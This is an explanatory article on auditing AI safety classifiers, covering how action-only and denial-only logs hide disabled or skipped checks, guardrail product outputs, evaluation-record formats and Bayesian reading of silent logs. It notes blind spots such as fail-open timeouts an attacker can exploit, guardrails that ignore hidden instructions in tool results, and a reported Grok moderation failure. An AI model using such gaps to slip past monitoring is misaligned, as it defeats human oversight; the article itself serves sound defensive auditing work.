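# Logging refusals and skipped safety checks in AI systems

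## What ordinary logs record and what they leave out

A log is a computer system's record of its own activity, with one entry for each event its designers chose to record. Administrators use logs to find faults, and auditors use them to establish who did what. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended that standards bodies develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. One of their questions was whether a regulator could trace the steps that led to an accident with an autonomous vehicle.

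An ordinary log may have no entry for an action that an AI system refused, a check that changed nothing, or a check that never ran. Suppose an operator claims that a filter inspects every request to the system. Most requests are harmless, so the filter usually changes nothing. An auditor who reads the log may therefore be unable to tell whether the filter was working or somebody had switched it off.

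### An assistant with a safety classifier

A company might run an assistant built on a language model, which staff ask to send emails, refund customers or delete files. The assistant does this through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and other software carries out. Each tool call goes through a safety check before it runs.

The check is a guardrail, a component outside the main model that inspects a request, an output or a tool call and can stop it. This company's guardrail is a safety classifier, which is itself a model. It scores each tool call, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, compares the score with a threshold (the value at which the company wants calls stopped), and returns a verdict of allow or deny. With a threshold of 0.8, it allows a refund that scores 0.15 and denies a bulk deletion that scores 0.93. If the classifier crashes, times out or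 never starts, it returns no verdict.

The decision point is the component that produces the verdict, and the enforcement point is the component that allows or blocks the tool call. One program can do both jobs. If they are separate and the decision point cannot stop the action, engineers call the deployment advisory.

Discussions of trustworthy logs use three terms from cryptography. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data gives a different string. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the keyholder signed exactly that data. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry or removing one from the middle breaks the link that follows.

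All three protect integrity, meaning that nobody altered the existing entries. Completeness is a separate property that requires an entry for every event that should have one. A refusal that no component recorded leaves no broken link in a hash chain, because it was never part of the chain.

### Four cases in a log of actions

The simplest way to log the assistant is to have each tool write an entry when it does something. The email server records a sent message, and the payment system records a refund. The table shows what this action-only log would contain for a refund in each of four cases. If the classifier fails, a system designed to fail open lets the action through, while one designed to fail closed blocks it.

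| The check | The refund | Entry in an action-only log |
|---|---|---|
| Ran and allowed | Goes out | "Refund issued" |
| Ran and denied | Does not go out | None |
| Ran and failed before reaching a verdict | Goes out if fail-open, does not if fail-closed | "Refund issued" or none |
| Never ran, because somebody switched it off or the call went around it | Goes out | "Refund issued" |

Ordinary logs record a refund the same way whether a classifier approved it or never checked it. They also leave out denials, so an empty log can mean either that the classifier refused every request or that nobody made one.

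Statistics only partly help a reader of the log detect that a check has been turned off. Suppose the assistant attempts 1,000 tool calls a day and the classifier denies 20 of them, so the log gains 980 entries. After an operator turns the classifier off, the log gains 1,000. Ordinary variation in traffic would easily hide a rise of 2 per cent, and the reader has no separate count of attempts to compare with the number of entries.

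B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, traces the gap in ordinary logs to where the recording happens. If a system writes a record only when it acts, the log will show actions that broke a prohibition but not permissions that nobody used. For example, if a manager approves a refund for any time before Friday and the assistant never issues it, the action log looks the same as if the manager had never approved anything.

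B proposes recording the decision, because "a decision exists whether or not the action follows". The component that authorises actions issues a signed record of every decision, whether it permits or denies the action. The log therefore includes refusals and the manager's unused approval. In the assistant's case, the classifier or the software around it would write one entry for the refund that scored 0.15 and another for the deletion that scored 0.93.

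The document is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One person submitted it, and it is not a standard. The author, Bradley B of the company 11 AI Blockchain Developments, draws on experience with an authorisation system that signs both allowed and denied actions, and on reports from other developers on a mailing list. That is thin evidence for claims about what most systems do. The point about where the recording happens doesn't depend on this evidence, because an action that does not occur cannot produce a log entry.

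Decision records also miss some events. B acknowledges that its model covers only systems that ask for a decision. A tool call that reaches the payment system without passing the classifier prompts no decision, so the decision log alone would look the same as if nobody had requested the refund. A reader can find the gap by matching the decision log against the payment system's log, call by call, and looking for refunds that have no verdict. A crashed check leaves the same gap. Telling it apart from a check that never started requires another entry, written when the request arrives and before any check begins.

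### Logs with the opposite bias

B also writes that very few systems keep records of what they refused and that almost none sign those records. The first claim is too strong for logs in general. Access-control systems, which decide which users and programs may access which files, often keep records of refused requests and discard records of permitted ones.

SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux), a part of the Linux operating system, checks what a program tries to do against a policy. According to the Gentoo Wiki, the documentation of one Linux distribution, an allowed operation simply continues, while a refused one leaves an entry in the audit log unless a rule suppresses it. An example entry in Red Hat's *SELinux denials in the Audit log* includes the refused operation (read), the program that attempted it (a web server), its process number, the directory it tried to read, and the security labels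 of both the program and the directory.

By default, SELinux logs denials but not granted permissions, according to an early guide to SELinux for Red Hat's system that CentOS keeps in its archive. A policy author who wants to log a grant has to add an "auditallow" rule. The standard policy in that guide had one such rule, which covered loading a new policy, changing the policy's settings, and switching enforcement on or off. A person would need these permissions to weaken SELinux itself.

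SELinux doesn't log even every denial. Programs often probe for more access than they need, and the harmless refusals would fill the log, so policy authors write "dontaudit" rules that stop SELinux from logging these refusals. Such rules are common in standard policy, according to Red Hat's *Possible Causes of Silent Denials*, and they make troubleshooting harder. An administrator can suspend all of them with one command. The example policy in Gentoo Wiki's *Where to find SELinux permission denial details* contains 5,341 dontaudit rules and one auditallow rule. These counts don't measure how many refusals go unlogged in practice, but they show how much policy authors have shaped what the log contains.

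SELinux can also log nothing because it never examined the request. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that Linux checks ordinary file permissions first and consults the SELinux rules only if those permit access. If only the system administrator's account and group can read a web page's file, the web server cannot open it, and SELinux logs nothing. A missing entry can therefore mean that SELinux allowed the access, refused it under a dontaudit rule, or never checked it. The reader needs the product's documentation and settings to tell which.

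A log that holds only denials records the table's refused tool call, which a log of actions only omits. It has no entry for the approved refund or for the refund that no classifier saw. Both kinds of log therefore fail on these two refunds.

### What the older security standards require

Computer security's rules for audit records are much older than the use of classifiers with language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish the event's type, time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. Outcomes include indications of success or failure, so an entry that meets AU-3 can record a refusal as an outcome.

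A different control, AU-2, governs whether a refusal is logged at all. Under it, each organisation selects which types of event to log and gives reasons for the selection. NIST's examples include failed logons and failed accesses. But NIST also accepts that an organisation may have a system that can log every file access, successful or not, and turn that logging on only in specific circumstances because of the burden on performance.

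The outcome that AU-3 requires in each of the assistant's log entries also need not include anything about a safety check. If the company selects "refund" as an event type, the outcome "success" meets the requirement and means only that the payment went through. NIST defines an event as "an observable occurrence in a system", and a check that never started is hard to fit under that definition. A company can address this by selecting the classifier's verdicts, failures and shutdowns as event types, which NIST permits but does not spell out for AI guardrails.

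Requirement FAU_GEN.1 in the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, requires a product to record when its audit functions start up and shut down, and whether each logged event succeeded or failed. Red Hat, for instance, documents a start-up entry in its certificate software with the outcome "Success". The start-up and shutdown entries show when logging was on. If the log opened at 08:00 and closed at 18:00 with no denial in between, a reader has some reason to think that no denial of a logged type occurred. Without those two entries, logging might have been off that afternoon.

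But entries for the start and stop of auditing cover only the logger, which can keep running after the classifier has stopped. Two other provisions could help record when a classifier is switched off or stops. The Common Criteria lists the enabling and disabling of "analysis mechanisms", which search system activity for signs of a security violation, among the events that a product should be able to audit. A company that treated its classifier the same way would have a log entry when somebody switched it off. Red Hat's *System Lifecycle Auditing* lists Linux log entries for the start and stop of individual services and for an audit program that stops on an error, which analysts can use to identify crashed systems. A classifier that runs as its own service would leave start and stop entries too. Neither provision would record a tool call that bypassed a working classifier.

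The Common Criteria also grades how much a product records. For controls on information flow and on access to files and other objects, the "minimal" grade covers only permitted flows and successful requests, while the "basic" grade covers all flow decisions and access requests. A product can therefore meet the minimal grade for these controls without recording any refusals, which is the reverse of the SELinux default.

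### Two separate requirements

The auditor can use a log to answer their question about the assistant only if the log meets two requirements, and a log can easily meet one but not the other.

The log must record a denial in as much detail as a permission and protect both records equally well. This requirement can be called "denial symmetry", though that is not an established standard term. B likewise requires any component that authorises actions to retain its denial records and sign them with the same integrity protection as its permission records. B adds that the decision must be enforced for a denial record to be good evidence that the action did not happen. In an advisory deployment, an email may have been sent despite the denial.

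The log must also record the check's result each time it permits an action. "Refund issued" is not enough; the log also needs an entry showing that the classifier returned "allow" for that particular refund. A reader who finds a refund without a matching result can then infer that the check failed, it never ran, or its record was lost. The entry must come from the check itself. If the payment system writes "safety check: passed" into every refund as a fixed field, the field will keep appearing after somebody removes the classifier.

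Suppose the company builds only denial symmetry. The payment system writes an entry for each refund, and the classifier writes an equally full, signed entry for each denial. Then an engineer disables the classifier during an update and forgets to turn it back on. The denial entries stop while the refund entries continue as usual, so the log looks the same as it would in a week when nobody asked for anything harmful.

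Suppose instead that the company records every "allow" verdict and no denials, much as the minimal grade of the Common Criteria would permit for information flows. The disabled classifier now shows up immediately as a run of refunds without verdicts. But if a customer complains that the assistant wrongly refused a refund, the log will contain no record of the refusal, and the company cannot use it to measure how often the classifier makes that mistake.

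## Reading a log in which the safety check left no entry

An auditor of an existing system usually cannot change what it logs, but they can work out what a missing entry might mean. For each check, they need to know what the system writes when the check allows a request, denies one, fails with an error, times out, or is disabled. If two of these cases leave the same entry, or both leave nothing, the auditor cannot use the log to tell them apart.

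### The procedure

1. List every check separately. A filter on the user's request and a filter on the model's answer are two checks even if one product supplies both, because one can fail while the other keeps working.
2. Write down what each check returns in each of the five cases. The maker's documentation is the place to start, but the version and settings in use decide which parts of it apply.
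3. Find out how much of this the company stores. Guardrail products often return their result to the program that called them, and if that program discards the result, no log will contain it.
4. Mark the cases that look alike, and note for each one whether the action went ahead.

Documentation often omits some cases. The auditor may have to work out the missing ones by sending test requests or stopping the check on a test copy of the system.

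If the company's classifier logs only its denials, for example, an approval, an error, a timeout and a disabled classifier all look the same in the log, because none of them leaves an entry. If the classifier also fails open, the refund goes out in all four cases.

### Four guardrail products

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs a content filter on both the user's prompt and the model's answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a program that sends a blocked prompt gets an HTTP 400 error. If the filter blocks the answer instead, the program gets the ordinary success code, 200, and the field giving the reason the text ended reads "content_filter". The filter fails open, meaning that when it is down or cannot finish in time, the program receives the unfiltered answer with code 200 and an ordinary reason for ending. Only a separate error object contains the message "The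 contents are not filtered".

If a company stores only the code and the reason the answer ended, its log entry is the same whether the filter approved the answer or never examined it. Storing the whole response helps more in some versions of the service than in others. In the overview's example, an answer that passed the filter comes with no moderation details. But Microsoft also lists versions, including the general release 2024-02-01, that always return ratings. In those versions, a harmless answer is rated "safe" for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, which is direct evidence that the filter ran.

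The settings of an Azure deployment are weaker evidence. A developer can name a different guardrail in a text request, and Azure will use it for that request instead of the one assigned to the deployment. An auditor therefore can't tell from the deployment's settings alone which guardrail handled a particular request.

Model Armor is Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and answers. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines its output format, which gives each filter one field for whether it ran and another for whether it found a match. A sample response in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* includes a sensitive-data filter that ran successfully and found nothing. Another field covers the whole request and reads "success" if all the filters ran, "partial" if some did not, and "failure" if none did. Google lists server errors and permission problems as possible reasons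 a filter did not run.

The auditor needs the execution field because the match field might not show that a filter never ran. Google does not specify which match value is returned for a filter that didn't run. It defines the overall result "no match found" to mean that no filter met its matching criteria, which is also true if no filter ran. A company that logged only the overall result might therefore store the same value for a harmless prompt and one that no filter examined.

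Amazon's equivalent is Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's reference page *apply-guardrail*, the command that runs a guardrail on a piece of content has two output settings, INTERVENTIONS and FULL. With FULL, the response includes entries for filters that detected nothing. AWS does not state the default in its description of the option, so an auditor has to check which setting the company's program uses.

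Even FULL omits such entries for word filters and custom text patterns. The response partly makes up for this by including an overall action, which is "NONE" when the guardrail did not intervene, and a count of the units of content each type of policy processed. If the count for word filters is above zero and the response lists no words, the word filter apparently ran and found nothing.

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects a company's programs to models from different providers, and it can also call other vendors' guardrails. LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* defines five guardrail statuses. Four are for a guardrail that allowed the content, allowed it but recorded a violation, blocked or modified it, or failed to respond. The fifth, "not_run", means that no guardrail ran on the request. The log also has a more detailed list with one entry for each guardrail that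 ran. If two guardrails should have run and only one did, the other is missing from the list, so the auditor has to compare the list with the guardrails that the company configured.

The table applies the procedure to all four products. It combines errors and timeouts because none of the makers labels timeouts separately.

| Product | Allowed | Denied | Error or timeout | Disabled or not run | Cases that can look alike |
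|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter (Microsoft) | Code 200, with safety ratings in some versions | Code 400 for a prompt, "content_filter" for an answer | Code 200, unfiltered answer and an error object | A filter set not to block can still return ratings | Allowed and failed, if the company stores only the code and the reason for ending |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Ran, no match | Ran, match found (no field for whether anything then blocked the content) | "Execution skipped", with an optional explanation | "Execution skipped" for a missing permission, no result if no program calls the service | Allowed and skipped, if the company stores only the match result |
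| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Action "NONE", with entries for most non-detections under FULL | Action "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED" | An error code from the service | No result if no program calls the guardrail | Allowed and never called, if the company stores only interventions |
| LiteLLM (LiteLLM) | "success", or "guardrail_flagged" for a violation that did not block | "guardrail_intervened", also used for modified content | "guardrail_failed_to_respond" | "not_run" if no guardrail ran, no entry for one missing guardrail | Blocked and modified, in the status field |

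In most rows, the product returns enough information to tell an approval from a failure, and the log is ambiguous because of what the company chooses to store. The exception is a request that never reaches the product, because there is no response to store.

### Failures and exceptions that are easy to miss

Documentation is also not enough to determine what an installed system does. In the forum post *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, henry_coding101 (2025) reported that a list of banned words on Azure blocked prompts but not answers. The developer included a full response, which showed normal ratings for the prompt, so the filter had worked there, and an error indicating that it had not checked the answer.

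Microsoft advises developers to look for an error object in the field "content_filter_results". In the posted response that field was empty, and the error was in a field named "content_filter_result", without the final "s". A program that followed the advice exactly would have found no error and treated the answer as checked. This is one developer's report, the replies did not establish a cause, and we can't tell from it how common the fault was. But an auditor can easily guard against it by requiring the expected ratings to be present and counting an empty field as a failure.

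A fault in LiteLLM left even less evidence. *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* (michelligabriele, 2026) describes guardrails that a company had attached to a particular model to check its answers. They ran when a program asked for the answer in pieces as the model wrote it (streaming). When a program asked for the whole answer at once, LiteLLM never added the guardrail's name to the list of checks to run, so it skipped the guardrail without warning.

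The project merged the fix in March 2026. An earlier fix for the same problem had covered only the checks that run before the model is called. During the fault, a company's settings would have listed the guardrail as active, and an auditor who relied on them would have been wrong about every non-streaming answer. The procedure's "disabled" case therefore has to include checks that everyone believes are enabled.

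Some gaps are deliberate. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes settings that limit a guardrail to streaming or non-streaming requests, and others that stop some guardrails from reading the developer's instructions to the model or the results of tool calls. If a guardrail skips tool results, the status "success" means only that it approved the rest of the conversation. The log would still show "success" if an email the assistant fetched with a tool contained hidden instructions.

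LiteLLM also has an advisory mode, "logging_only", in which the guardrail scans the request and the answer after the call has finished and never blocks anything. The log includes verdicts that would have blocked the call. But unless an administrator changes the default setting, LiteLLM skips the scan of the answer if the guardrail fails on the request or would have blocked it. The log then has no verdict on the answers to the requests that the guardrail rated most suspicious.

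### What silence is worth over a period

An auditor whose log records only denials can still learn something from a long run without any. Suppose a working classifier denies 1 per cent of requests. The probability that a single request leaves no denial is then 1 if the classifier is disabled and 0.99 if it is working. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. It measures how far the absence of a denial should shift the auditor's belief towards the classifier being off, and a ratio so close to 1 barely shifts it.

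Silence over many requests counts for more. If the requests are independent, a working classifier denies none of n requests with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 300 requests this is 0.049. Suppose the auditor began by thinking there was a 1 per cent chance that somebody had switched the classifier off for the whole period. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

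chance it was off = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.049) ≈ 0.17.

The same calculation for other numbers of requests gives the following results.

| Requests without a denial | Probability if the classifier was on | Chance that it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 17% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 99.6% |

A working classifier would leave no entries across the 300 requests only about one time in twenty. But the auditor had good reason to think switch-offs were rare, so the classifier is still roughly five times more likely to have been on than off. The lack of entries is a reason to investigate, for instance by checking when the service started and stopped, but it isn't enough to conclude that the classifier was off.

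The result depends heavily on how often the classifier normally denies a request. In the earlier example, the assistant attempted 1,000 tool calls a day and the classifier denied 20. At that rate, the probability that a working classifier would deny nothing all day is about two in a billion, so a single day without denials would be near proof that something had changed. If the normal rate is only 0.1 per cent, a working classifier has a 0.74 probability of denying none of 300 requests, so seeing no denials raises the chance that it was off from 1 per cent to just 1.3 per cent.

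Denials are also probably not independent, since one user who keeps rephrasing a forbidden request can cause ten in a row. If denials usually come in bursts of ten, a rate of 1 per cent means only one burst per thousand requests, and 300 requests without an entry are again weak evidence.

The auditor also needs the number of requests, which a denial-only log does not contain. They have to get it from another source, such as the payment system's log or the model provider's bill. Without it, they cannot tell a week with 20 requests from a week with 20,000.

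A lack of denials in the log does not identify the cause, even when it is strong evidence that something changed. An engineer might have raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 by mistake, or the users who caused most of the denials might have left. The calculation also compares only a classifier that was off for the whole period with one that was on throughout. A single denial shows that the classifier was not off for the whole period, but it could still have been off for an hour that day.

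The calculation therefore applies to a period and can't establish whether the classifier checked a particular refund. If a customer disputes the refund issued at 14:05, a normal number of denials that day suggests that the classifier was generally working, but that refund could still have bypassed it.

### A legal rule on missing records

Courts in the United States face a related question when one side argues that something did not happen because a business has no record of it. Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an exception to the usual ban on hearsay, allows a party to offer the absence of a record as evidence if the business regularly kept records of that kind of matter. The other side can have the evidence excluded by showing that the source of the information or other circumstances make it untrustworthy. The rule does not determine how much the evidence proves.

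The requirement of regular record-keeping is a useful test for a safety log too. If a company regularly records denials but not approvals, a missing denial is evidence that the classifier did not deny the refund, but not evidence that the classifier examined the refund and approved it.

The exception for untrustworthy records also applies to missing entries. If the logger crashed at 13:50 and restarted at 14:30, an auditor should give no weight to the missing denial at 14:05, however reliable the log was on other days.

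### What outsiders could check about Grok

People outside a company usually have no log to read. Kamimura (2026) gives an example from January 2026 in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, an Internet-Draft proposing a format for refusal records that outsiders could verify. In Kamimura's account, xAI's Grok generated millions of harmful images while xAI claimed that its moderation systems were working, and outsiders had no way to verify whether Grok had refused any requests.

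Kamimura offers this account as a reason to adopt the proposed format and cites no source for it in that passage. It is better read as an advocate's summary than as independent evidence about the incident. Readers can assess the logical point separately, since it doesn't depend on the exact number of images.

If outsiders count one million harmful images from Grok, those images could have come from one million harmful requests with no filter running, or from 100 million with a filter that stopped 99 per cent. Whatever moderation existed let a great deal through, but outsiders can't tell from the images whether a filter ran, because any refused requests left no images to count.

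Outsiders could also have sent their own prompts. A refusal would have shown that Grok refused that prompt at that moment, which is little help in judging how it had treated other people's requests the week before. Outsiders would have needed the number of requests and the verdict on each one, which only the provider could record. Kamimura acknowledges that the proposed format would not fully solve this problem. It makes logged refusals verifiable, but it could not by itself detect an AI system that generated images without logging anything.

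## Recording every request, every check and every outcome

In Kamimura's format for refusal records, an AI system writes one record when a request arrives and another when it has dealt with the request. A reader can then look for requests that have no second record, which isn't possible with a log of actions or a log of denials. The format doesn't show whether a safety check ran between the two records, so a company that wants to show this has to add a record for each check.

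### Attempts and outcomes

The system first writes an ATTEMPT, before any safety evaluation begins. It contains an identifier, the time, the name of the system, the type of input (such as text or an image) and a hash of the prompt, but not the prompt itself. The system then evaluates the request and writes exactly one outcome, which refers back to the ATTEMPT's identifier:

- DENY, if the system refused the request.
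- GENERATE, if it produced the content.
- ERROR, if it failed while processing the request. An ERROR does not count as a policy decision.

The order matters because a system that wrote its first record after the check could leave out every request that the check found harmful. In the August 2026 revision of the draft, Kamimura claimed that writing the ATTEMPT first "prevents" this selective logging. The October revision correctly weakens the claim. Once the system has registered an ATTEMPT with an outside log service, a reader can see if its outcome is missing, but the operator can still fail to write the ATTEMPT at all.

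Kamimura wrote the format for systems that generate content and refers readers to a separate draft for refused actions by AI agents. The same pattern fits the company's assistant if GENERATE stands for a tool call that went ahead. The assistant would need a separate ATTEMPT for each tool call, because one message from a staff member can lead to three refunds and the format doesn't allow three outcomes for one ATTEMPT.

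People have little practical experience with the format. As of the October revision, Kamimura knew of no implementation from outside the organisation that publishes the format. That organisation had its own proof of concept, but nobody had assessed it against the draft.

### What the totals can reveal

If every ATTEMPT has exactly one outcome, the totals must agree:

ATTEMPTs = DENYs + GENERATEs + ERRORs

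Kamimura calls this rule the completeness invariant and lists three ways to violate it. An ATTEMPT without an outcome means the log is incomplete or the system is still working on the request. An outcome without an ATTEMPT means somebody fabricated the outcome or the logger missed the request. Several outcomes for one ATTEMPT mean the data is corrupted.

The totals can agree even when attempts and outcomes don't match one to one. Suppose ATTEMPT 17 has both a DENY and a GENERATE, while ATTEMPT 18 has no outcome. There are two attempts and two outcomes, so the totals agree despite two violations. Kamimura therefore also requires each outcome to refer to one ATTEMPT and forbids two outcomes from sharing one, so a reader has to match the records by identifier. Matching them still would not reveal that somebody had deleted an ATTEMPT together with its outcome.

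A reader also needs to know how long an outcome can take. If the assistant normally finishes a refund within 30 seconds, an ATTEMPT from 14:05 that still has no outcome at 15:00 needs an explanation. If managers have two days to approve large refunds, the same gap may be normal. Kamimura recommends that companies document the delays they expect.

### How a disabled classifier passes the test

The invariant can hold whether or not the classifier is running. A GENERATE record must refer to its ATTEMPT, but it doesn't have to include a safety check result. The ATTEMPT may name the content policy, but the system writes that name before the evaluation starts, so the name shows at most which policy the system was going to apply.

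The log therefore records GENERATE both when the classifier approved a refund and when the refund never reached the classifier. It most likely also records GENERATE when the classifier crashed and a fail-open system let the refund through, because the format allows only one outcome and the refund did go out. Kamimura's scheme separates these three cases from denials and from errors that blocked the refund, but not from each other.

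Suppose the assistant attempts 10,000 tool calls over ten days, and the log contains 200 DENY, 9,780 GENERATE and 20 ERROR records. These add up to 10,000, as they should. But the classifier was off for 500 of the calls that went ahead, because a software update had disabled it for one type of refund.

The number of denials would not reveal that the classifier had reached no verdict on 500 calls. It denied about 2.1 per cent of the calls on which it did reach a verdict, so it would have denied only about 11 of the 500, and a shortfall of that size is within ordinary variation. The 500 calls were also spread over ten days among calls that the classifier did check, so they left no suspiciously long run without a denial.

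A separate record for each check reveals the problem. Suppose the classifier caused all 20 errors by crashing or timing out, and the system failed closed. The records would then look like this:

| Outcome | Outcome records | Evaluation records | Missing evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENY | 200 | 200 "deny" | 0 |
| GENERATE | 9,780 | 9,280 "allow" | 500 |
| ERROR | 20 | 20 "timed out" or "crashed" | 0 |
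| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |

Because each evaluation record refers to an ATTEMPT, the reader can also identify the 500 unchecked calls and might notice that they were all for the same type of refund.

### What an evaluation record contains

An evaluation record needs seven fields. The example is for the refund that scored 0.15.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt identifier | The ATTEMPT that the check belongs to | 4417 |
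| Check identifier | The check and its version | Refund classifier, version 12 |
| Status | Whether the check finished and, if not, why | Completed |
| Verdict | Allow or deny, left empty if the check did not finish | Allow |
| Score | The number that the classifier compared with its threshold | 0.15 |
| Policy hash | A hash of the policy that the check applied | A string of 64 characters |
| Time | When the check returned its verdict or the system gave up on it | 14:05:02 |

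Kamimura's format allows extra fields, so a company could put all this in the GENERATE record instead. Separate records are better because a request may go through several checks, each with its own result. Each result should also come from the check itself, not from the system that produced the output, which writes the GENERATE record.

The status field separates a completed check from five reasons for not having a verdict:

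| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The check returned a verdict | The classifier allowed the refund |
| Not applicable | The check does not cover this type of request | An image filter and a request that contains only text |
| Skipped by design | The check covers this type of request, but a rule made it unnecessary this time | A cheaper check had already cleared the request |
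| Timed out | The check did not answer within its time limit | No score after two seconds |
| Crashed | The check returned an error or stopped running | The classifier ran out of memory |
| Disabled | Somebody had switched the check off | An engineer turned it off during an update |

The five reasons call for different responses. A rise in timeouts may mean that the classifier needs more computing power, or that somebody is sending requests designed to slow it down. Kamimura notes that a high rate of ERROR records can come from operational problems or adversarial inputs. In a fail-open system, an attacker who can make the classifier time out can get around it, so the company should investigate requests that cause timeouts. If a check is recorded as "disabled", the company should find out who switched it off and whether they had permission.

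A crashed or disabled classifier can't write its own record, so the software that routes tool calls to it has to write every status except "completed". That software must not fill in "completed" as a default. If a fault means it fails to detect that it should have called the classifier, it will write nothing, as happened with the 500 refunds.

For a fixed set of checks, the number of evaluation records should equal the number of ATTEMPTs multiplied by the number of checks. With three checks and 10,000 ATTEMPTs, there should be 30,000 records, and a shortfall means that the software skipped a check or lost its record. If the company adds or removes a check during the period, anyone reading the log has to count the records from before and after the change separately.

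The reader then confirms that, for each tool call that went ahead, every check either allowed the call or was recorded as "not applicable" or "skipped by design". If the software had written 500 "disabled" records, the totals would have agreed, and only this second test would have found the refunds. It also finds calls that went ahead despite a "deny", which happens in an advisory deployment or when the enforcement point fails.

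Existing formats cover only part of this. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each decision about an AI agent's tool call. The receipt can list the evidence behind the decision and give each item one of five states: satisfied, unverified, stale, failed or not applicable. "Failed" appears to mean that the evidence counted against the action. The format has no separate state for a check that crashed, and the closest is "unverified".

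Farley makes a more useful distinction for the sandbox, the operating system's containment around an agent. An optional field gives the sandbox's state as "enabled", "disabled" or "unavailable", so a reader can tell a sandbox that somebody turned off from one that the machine didn't have. Logs should record the same distinction for classifiers, in a mandatory field, because a reader learns nothing from an optional field the company left out.

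### Checks that a cascade skips

Some systems deliberately skip a compute-intensive check for most requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful information despite its safeguards. The system is a cascade of two classifiers. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange, meaning the user's prompt together with the model's answer. Exchanges it flags go to the second classifier, which is more accurate but uses more compute, instead of being refused.

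In one version, about 10 per cent of traffic reached the second classifier. The first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange, so 100 exchanges took about 33 units in the first stage and 10 in the second, where one unit is the compute the second classifier uses on one exchange. The first stage therefore used about 77 per cent of the total, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Running the second classifier on every exchange would have taken 100 units instead of 43.

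This saving can hide skipped checks in the log. In 10,000 exchanges, the second classifier does not run on about 9,000 because the first one cleared them. If it was also off for 50 of the exchanges that the first classifier flagged, the log would show about 9,050 exchanges without a second-stage record, and a reader could not tell from that total that 50 checks had been missed.

Recording "skipped by design" for the 9,000 makes the other 50 easy to spot. The reader can also verify the status, because each check skipped by design should have a matching first-stage record showing that the first classifier finished and didn't flag the exchange. If the first classifier flagged the exchange and the second still has the status "skipped by design", something went wrong. This test requires a third value, "escalate", in the first classifier's verdict field, because flagging an exchange neither allows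 nor denies it.

The first stage of the system's final version uses even less compute. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe screens all traffic. The probe is a very small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it generates text. When it flags an exchange, a combination of a probe and a separate classifier makes the final decision.

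Cunningham and colleagues tested this version in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking anything. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of that traffic. At that rate, there is about a 61 per cent chance that a working system would flag nothing in 1,000 exchanges, so an auditor would need the first stage's records to know that the system was on.

The paper's abstract and Anthropic's article both give 0.05 per cent as a refusal rate, although a shadow deployment refuses nothing. A log that recorded evaluations and outcomes separately would distinguish flagged exchanges from refused ones, because a flagged exchange in a shadow deployment has a "deny" from the classifier and a GENERATE from the system.

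The classifiers in the earlier cascade assess the prompt first and then the answer, in batches of tokens (short pieces of text), as the model writes it. If a classifier crashes halfway through a long answer and the system fails open, the second half goes unchecked. The evaluation record should therefore include the last token that the classifier examined. The recorded outcome should also show how much of the answer the user received, since they may have read several paragraphs by the time the system stops the answer and writes a DENY.

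### States that last

Evaluation records cover single requests, but a reader also needs to know about lasting conditions, such as a refund waiting for a manager or a classifier that somebody has switched off. B's draft on decision records requires a system to write a record whenever it enters any state that somebody relying on the log may need to reason about.

B's reason is that a manager may forget a refund, and if the assistant records an outcome only once the manager has decided, that refund will never have one. In Kamimura's scheme it would remain an ATTEMPT without an outcome and look the same as a refund whose outcome the logger lost. Under B's rule, the assistant writes "held for approval" at 14:05. If nothing follows, the log still shows the refund as on hold, and a reader can tell that the assistant made that entry. Farley's format handles this case with the decision "require_approval"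 and a later receipt if the action goes ahead.

B acknowledges a limit of the rule. The 14:05 entry would look the same whether the manager was reviewing the refund or the request had dropped out of the manager's queue, so B forbids readers from treating such an entry as evidence of progress.

B rejects having the assistant repeat "still on hold" every hour. If the repeats stopped at 16:00, the manager could have decided and the logger lost the decision, or the assistant could have crashed. The meaning of the hold record would then depend on whether the system was running. B would leave liveness (whether a component is still running) to a separate mechanism with its own interval and rules for failure.

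This is a good argument for keeping the two kinds of record separate, but not for leaving liveness unrecorded. Suppose the classifier starts at 08:00 and writes an entry, crashes at 13:50 without writing one, and starts again at 14:30. If the log has only start and stop entries, a reader will see two starts with no stop between them. The reader can tell that the classifier went down during those six and a half hours, but not when.

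A heartbeat, a short signal that a component sends at a fixed interval, would narrow this down. With one heartbeat a minute, the signals would end at about 13:50. The reader could then conclude that the classifier was running when one refund went out at 13:20 and was probably down when another went out at 14:05.

A missing heartbeat is also ambiguous, because the classifier may have stopped or the network may have lost the signal. But this ambiguity no longer affects what the hold record means. The company can also decide in advance how many missed signals count as a failure. B points out that routing protocols, which direct traffic between networks, already set such limits as a stated multiple of the interval between signals.

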